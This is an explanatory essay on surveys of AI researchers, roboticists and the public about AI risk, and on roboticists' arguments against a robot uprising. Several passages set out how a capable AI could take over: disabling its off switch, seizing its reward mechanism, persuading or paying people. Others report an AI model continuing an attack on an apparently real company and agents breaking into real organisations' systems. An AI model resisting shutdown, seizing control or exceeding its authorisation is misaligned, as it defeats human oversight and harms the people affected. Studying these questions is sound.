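| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 3.95 | 3.71 | 4.71 |

Half of these specialists think an advanced machine will come to want to preserve itself, a premise many people associate with Skynet. Only about a third think people could always switch it off. At least 20 percent must have agreed both that catastrophic risks are overstated and that researchers should be concerned about them. Someone could reasonably hold both views by thinking that the danger is real but that headlines exaggerate it.

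Field found two clusters of answers. People who saw AI as a controllable tool tended to think that it would have no goals, that an off switch would work and that warnings were exaggerated. People who saw it as an uncontrollable agent expected self-preservation and wanted more caution. The disagreement about extinction therefore seems to rest on whether people expect advanced AI to be a tool or an agent. Respondents who wanted human-level AI soon gave the off switch a higher average rating (3.4) than those who never wanted it (1.8).

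The least concerned people were also the least familiar with the theory of AI safety. One of its central ideas is "instrumental convergence", which means that systems with very different goals will tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Field reports in his summary that only 21 percent had heard of it, but by his own table at least 37 percent must have, because the other 63 percent had either never heard of it or only heard of it. Field concludes that better explanations would help to persuade people. They might, but the link could also arise because people who already worry about AI read more about its dangers.

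The comparison between professions appears to include only seven safety researchers, since every average for that group is a whole number of sevenths. Most had taken part in a Cambridge fellowship to which Field also belonged. The difference between safety researchers and the rest is large enough to be believable, but its exact size means little with so few people.

Researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey thought AI systems were less likely to seek power than to behave unpredictably. Grace and colleagues asked respondents to rate how likely it was that some leading AI systems would have each of 11 traits by 2043. Of the respondents, 82.3 percent thought it likely or very likely that systems would find unexpected ways to achieve their goals. "Take actions to attain power" was the only trait with a median rating below an even chance.

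### What worries researchers most

Researchers worry more about people misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much concern each of 11 developments deserved over the next 30 years. Eighty-six percent answered "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, and 79 percent did so for the manipulation of public opinion. Seventy-three percent gave one of those answers for dangerous groups making powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and the same share did for authoritarian rulers controlling their populations.

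The order was similar in the 2024 round. Portfolio reports that 83 percent of researchers showed substantial concern about false information, 77 percent about manipulation, and 46 percent about a powerful AI with badly set goals. That last figure is still a large share for a scenario so close to the takeover story.

The share is far smaller when researchers have to name their own main worry. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), University College London researchers surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers to find out whether public debate about AI reflected their opinions. The team believes the survey is the largest of its kind. According to Portfolio, only 3 percent of respondents named existential risk when an open question asked for their primary concern.

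The 3 percent and 46 percent figures are compatible. A researcher can consider a runaway AI worth substantial concern and still name misinformation first. Similarly, most American voters who said extinction from AI was likely did not name AI as a top political issue.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes an attempt to rank dangers more systematically. In late 2025, 272 international AI experts rated 24 risks in three rounds. If AI development carried on as usual, they judged that 18 of the 24 had a more than 10 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe by 2030. If governments and companies took practical precautions, they still judged that five did:

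- dangerous capabilities
- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- centralisation of power.

These figures are less alarming than they look beside the AI Impacts median, even with a five-year deadline. The study counts more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses as a catastrophe, so one very expensive cyberattack would be enough. The list also includes several dangers that don't require a machine to rebel.

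After the AI incidents of summer 2026, the news site Cybernews ran a smaller survey, questioning 103 AI researchers between 1 and 9 October. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report on the results, reports that 30.4 percent found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and 33.3 percent found it somewhat plausible. Most still saw the main dangers in how people might use AI and in its effects on society, and 48.5 percent expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. The survey can't show whether the incidents changed researchers' minds, because it had so few respondents and no earlier round for comparison.

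### What roboticists have been asked

Walsh surveyed roboticists as a separate group in early 2017. He recruited Fellows of the robotics society of the IEEE, an engineering association, and authors from a leading robotics conference, and kept sending questionnaires until at least 100 had replied. He also surveyed 200 authors from two AI conferences and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write for the public. He asked everyone which of 70 occupations were at risk of automation within two decades, and when a computer would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

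| | Roboticists | AI experts | Readers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Occupations at risk, of 70 (mean) | 29.0 | 31.1 | 36.5 |
| 10% chance of human-level machines | 2033 | 2035 | 2026 |
| 50% chance | 2065 | 2061 | 2039 |
| 90% chance | 2118 | 2109 | 2060 |

The roboticists and AI experts gave very similar answers, and the small difference in the number of occupations was not statistically significant. So in 2017, working with physical machines doesn't seem to have made people much more sceptical about progress than working with software. This is a weak reason to expect the two groups to agree on takeover too, because Walsh didn't ask about it, and someone can believe that capable machines are coming and that people will keep control of them.

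Roboticists at a conference in China also voted on whether humanoid robots would replace most human workers by 2050, as part of a staged debate. Nautilus' *Are Humanoid Robots the End of Human Work?* reports that about 80 percent of some 3,000 attendees said no. A large majority voted no before the debate, and more did so afterwards. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, was not surprised, because he thinks people who work with humanoids know their limitations.

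The vote is not evidence for or against an uprising. An attendee might have voted no because robot hands are clumsy or because human workers are cheaper, and neither reason rules out a takeover by software. Only people who chose to attend that session voted, and they heard arguments between the two votes. They may also have an interest in how the public sees their field. The interviewer suggested this to Goldberg, who rejected the idea of a shared blind spot.

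AI researchers are also more cautious when asked about whole jobs. In the 2024 AI Impacts survey, they gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, according to Portfolio, but even odds that machines could take over every occupation by 2098. The 56-year difference is strange, since an occupation is largely a collection of tasks. After finding a similar difference in 2023, Grace and colleagues suggested that some people may think of physical work only when a question mentions occupations. If so, AI researchers and roboticists may appear to disagree partly because AI researchers are thinking of software while roboticists are thinking of physical work.

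### When both groups answer the same question

In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 671 AI researchers how far people's concerns about future AI risks came from misunderstandings of AI research. Almost 55 percent answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely", though they could be wrong about why people are concerned.

In Walsh's survey, the non-experts were readers of an article about an AI program beating top poker players. They expected an even chance of human-level machines 26 years earlier than the roboticists did and 22 years earlier than the AI experts did. These readers had just finished the article and were young, well educated and fairly affluent, so a random sample of the public might have given later dates.

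In more recent comparisons, by contrast, the public expects slower AI progress than experts do. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when an AI would succeed 80 percent of the time at software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives median answers of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. According to Portfolio, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71 percent of the panel's forecasts.

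The difference in samples may explain part of this reversal, but specialists have also changed their minds. The AI Impacts date for machines that beat people at every task moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2042 in the 2024 survey. That is only three years later than the date Walsh's readers gave, even though AI Impacts sets a stricter standard for the machines. The 2017 gap between the public and the researchers therefore can't be put down entirely to public error, because the researchers later moved towards the readers' view.

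Experts may still be too cautious. The institute also asked how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 percent success by the end of 2026. The median expert said 3.4 hours and the public said 3 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, an Anthropic model scored 3 hours and 6 minutes in an evaluation.

Experts are more hopeful than the public about the overall effect of AI. Portfolio reports that in a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 56 percent of AI experts but only 17 percent of American adults expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about the same period, and 57.5 percent of its experts and 42.0 percent of its public panel expected a positive impact. The expert figures are almost identical, but the public figures differ by 25 points, possibly because panel members who answer questions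 about AI every month feel differently from other Americans.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68.3 percent of researchers thought machines that can do every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction.

The institute's experts gave a 62 percent chance that, by 2050, an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. Superforecasters gave 70 percent, while the public gave only 35 percent. Forecasters most often had in mind errors in critical infrastructure and cyberattacks, followed by military systems. The public's estimate may be lower because specialists know of more ways an ordinary system can fail, while people who learned about dangerous machines from films expect the danger to come from one that turns hostile, but the survey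 didn't test this explanation.

The closest comparison on extinction comes from a survey of people attending an event on existential risk at Harvard University. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes the survey, which adapted the AI Impacts question on extinction and disempowerment. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40 to 60 percent range, compared with a median of 5 percent among AI researchers in 2023. People who go to such an event are likely to be worried already. The organisers also changed the wording slightly and offered ranges to choose from, and more than two years of rapid progress separated the surveys. The difference of about 45 points shows how worried an interested audience can be, but it is weak evidence about the public's views as a whole.

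### The gap in numbers

The same-question comparisons give these differences:

| Question | Specialists | Non-specialists | Non-specialists compared with specialists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Even chance of human-level machines (Walsh, 2017) | 2065 (roboticists), 2061 (AI experts) | 2039 | 22 to 26 years earlier |
| AI reliable at eight-hour software tasks (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | 2030 | 2037 | 7 years later |
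| Major AI harm event by 2050 (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | 62% | 35% | 27 points lower |
| Positive impact over 20 years (Pew, 2025) | 56% | 17% | 39 points lower |
| Positive impact over 20 years (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) | 57.5% | 42.0% | 15.5 points lower |
| Extinction or disempowerment (AI Impacts, 2023; Harvard audience) | 5% | About 50% | About 45 points higher |

None of the specialist figures for extinction come from a sample of roboticists. We can roughly compare AI researchers with the American public, though the researchers gave probabilities and the public chose from a list of words. In 2025, 53 percent of American adults thought it likely that AI would destroy humanity, and in 2026, 27 percent of voters called extinction from AI likely. In 2024, 26 percent of the researchers AI Impacts surveyed put the probability of extinction at 25 percent or more,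 so at most 26 percent thought it more probable than not.

If "likely" means a better than even chance, the share of the public who expect extinction is at least 1 percentage point higher than the share of AI researchers in one poll, and at least 27 points higher in the other. The real differences are probably bigger, because many of the 26 percent of researchers may have answered 25 or 30 percent, and their question also covered disempowerment without extinction. But people who tick "likely" in a poll might give a much lower number if asked for one, which would narrow the gap.

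The public's predicted dates are not consistently earlier or later than the specialists'. In 2017, Walsh's readers predicted dates decades earlier than the specialists did, but in 2026 the forecasting panel's public members predicted dates years later. All these dates are for machines reaching some level of ability. A takeover might come much later or never, and neither group gave a date for one.

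AI researchers and the American public are closest on their main worry, misinformation. In 2024, 83 percent of AI researchers thought that AI making it easier to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and in a separate poll 84 percent of Americans were concerned about technology's effect on misinformation. The questions differ too much for the one-point gap to be meaningful, but the two groups rank their concerns in a similar order. Americans put extinction well below hacking and lost jobs, and researchers put a badly aligned AI well below deepfakes and propaganda.

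## What roboticists argue about takeover

Roboticists who dismiss the robot uprising mostly point to things robots can't do, such as handle objects well, run all day on a battery or repair themselves. These are good reasons to disbelieve the plot of *The Terminator*, at least for the next decade or two. They are much weaker arguments against a takeover by software, which the AI researchers Stuart Russell, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio take seriously because a program could act through computer networks and people. A few roboticists have expected machines to displace or rule humanity. The evidence for roboticists' views comes from essays, books and interviews, which give their reasons but can't show how many colleagues agree.

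### Clumsy hands

Rodney Brooks built humanoid robots at MIT and co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he called it "pure fantasy thinking" to expect humanoids to match people at manual work within decades. Researchers had a robot arm stacking blocks in 1961, but the most common robot hand is still a pair of parallel fingers that open and close, a design from the mid-1960s. Nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for industry.

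Companies such as Tesla and Figure hope to solve the problem by training robots on videos of people working with their hands. Learning from large amounts of data has already worked for speech, pictures and language. Brooks objects that a video records how a hand moves but not what it feels. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone, according to Fortune (2025), and a person can find the right object in a bag without looking. He adds that the earlier successes depended on engineers first putting the data into a suitable form. Speech recognition, for example, built on decades of work by telephone engineers, who had learned which parts of a sound a listener needs, but there is no comparable tradition for touch.

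The best reply is the success of language models. Most researchers thought that a program would need some experience of the world to use language well, and Brooks admits that the models proved them wrong. One of his readers asked why robots couldn't likewise learn to use their hands from enough video. Brooks told other readers that his claim applied only to training with ordinary cameras, not to robots with other kinds of sensor. He therefore gives a reason to expect delay and a change of method, but not to think that robots will always be clumsy.

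Ken Goldberg, the Berkeley roboticist who was unsurprised by the conference vote on humanoid workers, says robots are better at acrobatics than at tasks that require dexterity. They can do backflips and run a half marathon faster than a person, he told Nautilus, but they can't tie a shoe or chop vegetables. When he tried to think of a job for a humanoid, he suggested night watchman, because it would only have to walk around.

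That example weakens the argument that robots lack the dexterity to be killers. Patrolling and chasing people take little manual dexterity, and a robot doesn't need fingers to fire a gun mounted on it. Poor dexterity is a much bigger obstacle to the part of the *Terminator* plot in which machines mine, build and repair everything they need.

Another weakness of robots is that they can fall over. Jean-Paul Laumond, a roboticist at the French national research centre CNRS, said in CNRS News' *Robots, those Misunderstood Machines* (2019) that gravity separates robotics from most AI. A user can correct a program that mixes up two faces in a photo album, but a robot topples over if the program that moves it fails.

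Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking humanoid, because its motors put a lot of energy into its legs whenever it loses its balance. The safety of small robots is a misleading guide to larger ones. Doubling every dimension of a robot multiplies its mass by eight, and Brooks estimates that it then needs at least eight times the energy. In a simple fall, the mass also drops from twice the height, so the robot hits the ground with 16 times the energy. A humanoid's lack of capability may therefore be what makes it dangerous to people nearby.

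### Power, repair and spare parts

Ruth Aylett and Patricia Vargas, roboticists who wrote the book *Living with Robots*, point out in *Why there won't be a robot uprising any time soon* that real robots, unlike those in films, often run out of battery after an hour or two. They add that human operators control many impressive robots remotely, sometimes from just outside the picture. Even a factory staffed entirely by robot arms depends on human preparation. Aylett and Vargas say that 90 percent of its cost goes on making the surroundings predictable enough for the arms to work in.

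When *Terminator 2* returned to French cinemas in 2026, 35 years after its release, CNRS Le journal asked two CNRS roboticists whether the film's vision of robotics had come true (*Terminator II avait-il raison ?*). In the film, the T-1000 freezes in liquid nitrogen, shatters and puts itself back together. The researchers pointed out that no robot can yet imitate even the human body's ability to heal after an injury, according to the French technology site Clubic (2026).

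Engineers have made some progress on helping robots cope with damage. IBTimes UK's *This robot can adapt to injuries* describes a walking robot that learned to limp efficiently about two minutes after being damaged. But its leg was still broken, and a person had to mend it. An army of such robots would lose parts faster than it could replace them unless it also controlled a large industry.

Dependence on people is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because people can keep supplying something that controls them. Thousands of people grow a dictator's food and service his cars because he pays them, frightens them or has convinced them that he is right. Workers at a power station might also keep it running without knowing that it powered a hostile program.

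Dependence on people does make deliberate extermination less likely. A system that needed people to run its power stations and planned ahead would have a strong reason to keep those people alive, at least until machines could replace them. This would not rule out a takeover that left people alive, or a disaster caused by mistake, whether or not the system would survive it, such as the nuclear war that the computer in *WarGames* nearly starts.

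### No wish to rule

Many roboticists see the idea that machines would want power as a confusion about words. Laumond told CNRS News that a robot can make choices as it carries out a program, but has no free will and doesn't "make decisions" in the usual sense. In *Let's Talk about Robotics and AI*, Laumond (2019) describes a man who, after a talk on humanoids, asked what would happen when such machines got artificial intelligence, although the talk had been about artificial intelligence. The man thought AI might mean a machine that was autonomous and made decisions. A roboticist replied that this was, in a sense, already true of the robots in the talk. The man then asked whether they were conscious.

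Aylett and Vargas say that machines can model emotions but can't have them. Brooks (2017) says that machines that take an active dislike to people are a Hollywood fantasy, and gives *2001*, *Colossus* and *I, Robot* as examples.

All of this is a good answer to Dr Gall in *R.U.R.*, but not to Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argues that even a robot built only to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid shutdown, because it can't fetch the coffee once it's off.

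Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, extends this reasoning from survival to power, arguing that more control helps with almost any aim. Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, described a related route to takeover in the essay *How Rogue AIs May Arise* (2023). Developers train many systems by giving them a numerical reward for good behaviour. A capable system might learn that it can get the highest reward by seizing the mechanism that issues it, and would then have a reason to stop people from taking that mechanism back.

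A machine would not necessarily resist. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Russell, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and two Berkeley roboticists, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel, showed that whether it does depends on how sure it is about what people want. Suppose a machine is considering an action that has a 60 percent chance of gaining its owner 10 points and a 40 percent chance of losing her 10. She knows which it is, and she will switch the machine off if the action is bad.

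| The machine's choice (invented figures) | If the action is good (60%) | If the action is bad (40%) | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | +2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the owner decide | +10 | 0 | +6 |

A machine that only wanted to do what was best for its owner would leave its off switch alone, because her decision whether to use it gives the machine information it lacks. But suppose the machine is certain that an action is good, and its owner would mistakenly switch it off one time in ten. If acting is worth 10 points and being switched off is worth 0, letting her decide is worth 9 points on average. The machine would do better to disable the switch, because its certainty about its goal makes it treat every objection as an error.

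Brooks doesn't think a machine could ever be in that position. He quotes an unnamed researcher's version of the paperclip example and replies that no such program could exist in the real world. He argues that a program clever enough to subvert human society would also understand the trouble it was causing. In the *MIT Technology Review* version of his essay, excerpted in Boing Boing's *Distinguished scientist on the mistakes pundits make when they predict the future* (2017), Brooks lists, among fears of things "not going to happen", an AI with different values that might try to destroy us. Brooks and Russell disagree about whether the same event could happen, while many other roboticists and AI researchers are discussing different events.

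Brooks is probably right that such a program would understand people. Language models can already explain in detail why nobody would want the universe turned into paperclips. But understanding an objection doesn't guarantee acting on it, just as a burglar can know that the owner wants to keep her television and still take it. In 2026, during a security test and not a bid for power, an AI model went on with an attack after working out that its target was probably a real company, according to Senioractu's *L'IA pourrait nous tuer, dit un lanceur d'alerte*.

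Brooks also rejects the demand for a mathematical proof that AI systems share human goals. He says large teams working for years can't prove that a 1,000-line program is safe from hackers, so nobody will prove much about a large AI system. He adds that people lived with horses for thousands of years without "a single theorem about horses", though horses are stronger than people and have desires of their own.

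The comparison with the horse shows that people can manage many dangers without proof, but it leaves out the main worry about control, since people could always out-plan the horse. Laumond thought proof mattered more than Brooks does. He wrote that certifying a robot requires showing that it does what its makers expect "and nothing more", and that roboticists use mathematical modelling to do so. If Brooks is right that this is hopeless for large AI systems, a robot run by one may never meet Laumond's standard.

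### Skill in one task and skill in another

Brooks calls it a mistake to assume that a machine that can do something difficult can also do related things, though the assumption is reasonable for people. His example was a program that could label a photograph as people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who could do that could also say what shape a Frisbee is and whether it is edible, but the program could not.

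Aylett and Vargas use the example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Chess has clear rules and a limited set of moves, which makes it more like a purpose-built factory than like the world outside. Deep Blue was very good at choosing moves, but a person had to move the pieces for it.

The humanlike shape of some robots makes this mistake more likely. Brooks said in 2024 that a robot's appearance "makes a promise about what it can do and how smart it is", according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by roboticist Rodney Brooks*. A robot with a face and hands seems to have all of a person's abilities, and film robots usually do.

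This argument has aged worse than the others. A single language model can now translate, write software, discuss a photograph and answer questions about Frisbees, although nobody built it specifically for any of those tasks. In 2017 Brooks wrote that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student could after a month of classes. AI models now complete software tasks that take a human expert hours. Aylett and Vargas's remark that chatbots falter beyond questions and answers is also out of date.

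AI's language abilities have carried over to other work with language and symbols much more readily than to controlling robotic hands and legs. *Robotique* (2026), the Académie des technologies' record of a meeting organised by the CNRS roboticist Abderrahmane Kheddar, notes that researchers didn't originally design AI to interact with the physical world, but that a considerable part of robotics now relies on it, including generative AI. Researchers also disagree about whether imitating human language amounts to reasoning like a human, according to Clubic.

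A takeover, though, depends on which skills a system combines. One that could break into computers, make money, plan ahead and persuade people would be dangerous even if it couldn't do manual tasks such as folding a shirt. The 2017 argument that every program is limited to one narrow skill would, if it still held, rule out both the *Terminator* plot and a takeover by software.

### Would people have time to correct mistakes?

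Brooks published his 2017 essay on his blog and another version in *MIT Technology Review* as "The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions". The "sins" are errors he thinks people make when they predict the future of AI. Several amount to expecting change to come too suddenly.

One mistake is to imagine a hostile superintelligence arriving in a world otherwise just like today's, as films often do. Brooks argues that less capable and less hostile machines would come first, and that people would gain experience with them and change both the machines and the world along the way. Another is to think that new technology spreads quickly. Brooks writes, in a passage quoted in Decision Management Community's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, that almost all innovations in robotics and AI take "far, far, longer" to come into wide use than people imagine.

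Brooks expects slow progress in robots for a physical reason. Computer chips became cheaper very quickly because engineers could keep shrinking their parts, but a robot that lifts a box needs motors and limbs strong enough to lift it. In remarks reported by Wladawsky-Berger (2025), Brooks guesses that today's robots may be about four times as large as they need to be, so their price could fall to a quarter at best. On that estimate, building a robot army would always cost a government more than copying a program costs a company.

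The weakness of this argument is that software doesn't need new motors. A company can update a program on millions of computers overnight, and the networks, phones and bank accounts an AI program might use already exist. The slow spread of robots is therefore weak evidence about how quickly such a program could gain influence.

Gradual change can also leave people unable to go back. Brooks uses GPS as an example of a slowly adopted technology that people underestimated in the long run. The American military began launching the satellites in 1978 to help it place bombs precisely, and nearly cancelled the program again and again. GPS now helps to keep the electricity grid synchronised and aircraft on course. Without it, Brooks says, people would be "cold, hungry, and quite possibly dead". His example also shows how a society can become dependent on a system over several decades without ever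 deciding to.

Other roboticists put more weight on human choice. In *5 reasons robots aren't going to take over the world* (2018), the Danish roboticists Krüger and Dolriis list hands, touch, control of movement and interaction with people as unsolved problems. Their fifth reason is that people don't have to build everything they can. Even if engineers solve the technical problems many decades from now, regulation could still prevent misuse. They predicted that robots would remain recognisable as machines for the next two decades, and made no claim beyond that.

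According to Clubic, the CNRS roboticists also think that the development of robotics results from political and economic decisions, so it is neither neutral nor inevitable. They cite European regulation of AI as evidence. They take *Terminator 2* seriously on this point because its generals give Skynet full powers in a crisis, believing that technology will solve their problem. They want research on humanoids to continue, with clear safeguards.

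The argument that people can choose what to build is the roboticists' most general, because it applies to dangerous programs as well as dangerous robots. But the fact that people could refuse to build them doesn't mean they will. A country or company that holds back may fear that a rival won't. The possibility of regulation is reassuring only if governments act on it, and they are unlikely to if experts have told them there is nothing to prevent.

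### Moravec, Warwick and de Garis

Hans Moravec built robots that navigated with cameras, first at Stanford and later at Carnegie Mellon University, so he knew how hard movement was. In *Mind Children* (1988), he observed that it is easier to make computers play draughts or pass an intelligence test as well as an adult than to make them see and move as well as a one-year-old. Researchers still call this Moravec's paradox. Brooks and Goldberg similarly contrast what robots do well with what any child can do.

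Moravec drew a different conclusion from it and expected robots with human intelligence to be common within fifty years, or by about 2038. He reasoned that machines would need enormous computing power to match human seeing and moving, because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to refine them. He estimated how much by comparing the retina with computer vision programs that did similar work, then scaling the result up to the whole brain. Computing was steadily getting cheaper, so he expected that much power to be affordable by then.

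Hans Moravec expected machines to do more and more of the work, run companies better than people could and eventually leave humanity behind. He did not expect a war. He regarded the machines as our children and was content for them to inherit the world. If other people were not content with that, it would still be a takeover.

His forecast is weakest where it infers ability from computing power. Computers did become vastly more powerful, but robots still lack a one-year-old's all-round skill with objects. Faster chips were not enough, which supports Brooks. But much of the recent progress in AI came from using far more computing power, which many researchers in the 1980s would not have expected to work so well.

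Kevin Warwick, a professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading, was more alarmed. His *March of the Machines* (1997) describes a 2050 in which machines rule and keep people to work for them. He argued that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, so machines that became more intelligent than humans would dominate humans. Warwick proposed that people upgrade themselves. In 2002 surgeons connected an electrode array to a nerve in his arm, and he used the signals to move a robotic hand.

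His comparison with animals reverses Brooks's comparison with horses, but it also has a gap. Intelligence gave humans the means to dominate animals, but they also had reasons to, such as needing food and land. A machine might have neither the reasons nor the opportunity. Russell's argument about off switches can be read as an attempt to fill the gap by showing how an ordinary task could give a machine a reason.

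Hugo de Garis tried to build artificial brains from evolving electronic circuits, and hoped to use one to control a robot kitten. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines with vastly more than human intelligence. "Cosmists" would want to build them, and "Terrans" would want to stop the Cosmists by force before it was too late. He thought the resulting war could kill billions of people.

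In de Garis's scenario, people do the killing before any machine has rebelled, so robots' poor dexterity and short battery life are irrelevant. The scenario does challenge the hope that people will simply choose not to build dangerous machines, because he expected them to fight over that choice. But he assumed that both sides would rather fight than compromise, and gave little evidence for it. Countries have argued bitterly over nuclear weapons and human cloning without a world war between supporters and opponents.

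Of the three, Moravec is most clearly a roboticist, while Warwick and de Garis worked on the borders of robotics, biology and AI. They show that someone can build robots without being a sceptic. They made their most famous predictions decades ago, before there was anything like today's AI to test them against. Their books are better evidence of what a roboticist could believe than of what is likely to happen.

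### Taking control without a body

Laumond thought that information was "not dangerous in and of itself" and became so only through the use people make of it. A doctor checks a diagnostic program's output and takes responsibility for the diagnosis, whereas a robot acts on its software's output without a person doing this first.

Hinton's case for worrying about software starts from the same fact. In talks after leaving Google in 2023, he argued that a system that couldn't pull levers itself could get people to pull them. Language models have learned from a great deal of writing about how people persuade and deceive one another. If a program became much better at this than any person, human control of the levers would be a weaker safeguard. A program could also pay people, since plenty of work, including work in laboratories and factories, can be arranged by email and paid for by bank transfer.

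Even some robot makers doubt that a hostile AI would bother with humanoids. In Gameblog's *Cette société teste ses robots humanoïdes en Ukraine*, Sankaet Pathak, whose company Foundation makes humanoids for military and commercial customers, says that an AI whose mission was to destroy humanity certainly wouldn't send 100,000 humanoids and would simply use drones or nuclear weapons. His remark is meant to make his products sound less sinister, but it is also a fair criticism of the film plot, because Skynet's robot soldiers are an expensive way to kill people.

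Brooks has a good objection to arguments of this kind. He asks us to imagine showing an iPhone to Isaac Newton. Newton might accept that it could play films and do sums, but he couldn't tell what its limits were. He might think it could run forever without charging, or turn lead into gold. Brooks says people who fear superintelligence treat it the same way. Whenever he points out a difficulty, they tell him he doesn't understand how powerful it will be, and nobody can refute that.

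The objection works against anyone who assumes that a clever enough program can persuade anybody of anything. Persuasion and hacking both have limits, since people disagree with one another, banks block payments and engineers can disconnect a network. But someone can argue that software could take over without assuming it has unlimited powers. They can name particular abilities, such as breaking into a company's servers, copying a program to another computer or talking an employee into giving up a password, and researchers can test each one. AI agents already showed the first ability in 2026, when they broke into the systems of real organisations. Keeping control for years against people trying to get it back would be far harder, and no system has come close to doing that.

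Some specialists think the discussion starts from a false picture of AI. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, told National Geographic in *L'IA pourrait-elle vraiment anéantir l'humanité ?* that current AI shares only its name with the thinking machines of science fiction. If she is right, Russell's argument might be valid but irrelevant to current AI, because it applies only to systems that plan towards a goal, and a language model alone may not do that. His argument is harder to dismiss for AI agents, since companies design them to pursue a task and find ways around obstacles.

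### What each argument would refute

The roboticists' arguments differ in how much they would rule out if they were sound:

| Argument | Against the *Terminator* plot | Against takeover in general |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots lack dexterity | Strong for now, especially against robot-run factories | Little force, because people have hands |
| Robots need people for power, parts and repair | Strong for now | Makes killing everyone self-defeating, but not controlling them |
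| Machines have no hatred or wish to rule | Removes Skynet's motive | Little force unless machines also have no reason to resist shutdown |
| Skill in one task doesn't carry over | Strong in 2017, weaker since | Would defeat it if still true |
| Change will be slow enough to correct | Strong for robot armies | Would defeat it if people noticed and acted in time |
| People can choose not to build such machines | Would defeat it if they did | Would defeat it if they did |

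Together, the arguments about hands, batteries and repair make an uprising like Skynet's look very unlikely in the near future, but they apply only to robots, not to AI software that acts without them.

The arguments that could rule out takeover in general are weaker. Language models with broad abilities have undermined the claim that machines have only narrow skills. The last two arguments are partly predictions about human behaviour, and they are less likely to hold if people rely on them. A government that expects to be able to correct mistakes still has to pay for inspectors, keep the ability to switch systems off and be willing to use it.

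Russell, Hinton and Bengio give reasons why a capable system might seek control. To take over, such a system would have to be built with goals that conflict with ours, escape notice, overcome resistance and stay in control. Their reasoning shows that the lack of hatred and bodies doesn't make this impossible, but it doesn't establish how likely each step is.

### Expertise and interests

Roboticists deserve a great deal of trust on physical questions. Brooks has sold thousands of robots to factories and knows how they break. But experience with grippers gives no special insight into whether a program could deceive its developers, and Brooks's judgement of what machines couldn't do in computer programming proved poor. AI researchers know more about how such programs learn, but a takeover would also depend on computer security, military command and politics, and Hinton has no more training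 in those than Goldberg does.

Both sides also have something to gain. Brooks's current company makes wheeled warehouse robots, and he says investors have asked him why he bothers when humanoids will soon do everything. He would benefit if they stopped believing that. He discloses this interest, and his scepticism about humanoids is unwelcome to much of his industry. Krüger and Dolriis were designing robots for care homes when they told readers not to fear an uprising, and such robots will sell only if residents and their families are comfortable with them. The CNRS researchers want support for humanoid research to continue.

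Brooks suspects that researchers who warn about AI have found an intellectually interesting problem and used their "well known voices" to present it as urgent. Russell and Bengio lead AI safety organisations, so they have an interest in people thinking the work is needed. Bender accuses AI companies of using the term to attract investors, and a company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising its abilities. It is harder to see what Hinton gained by leaving a well-paid job and saying that part of him regretted his life's work, although he became much more famous.

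These interests are a reason to check what each person says, but they don't show who is right. Outsiders can easily check most of the claims about hands and batteries, for example by watching whether a robot can tie a shoe. Claims about what goals a future program would have are much harder to check, so reputation and self-interest can sway an audience most on those.

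## What real robots and AI agents have done

By late 2026, humanoid robots could outrun any person but still failed at simple household jobs about half the time. According to official figures, roughly two workers a year died in robot-related accidents in both the United States and South Korea, most often during maintenance or repairs. In Ukraine, human operators were steering armed robots in combat. The events closest to the film plot came in 2026, when AI agents broke into the computer systems of real organisations without permission, although the agents had no bodies and showed no aim of ruling anyone.

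### Fast legs and clumsy hands

D1, a humanoid robot from the smartphone maker Honor, won a half-marathon for robots in Beijing in April 2026 and beat the human record by almost seven minutes. Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026) reports that about 40 percent of the robots navigated the course themselves, while people steered the rest by remote control. One robot fell and another hit a barrier. A second Honor robot finished two minutes before D1, but a person steered it, so the organisers added 20 percent to its time. D1 had blades instead of hands to cut air resistance, according to Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026).

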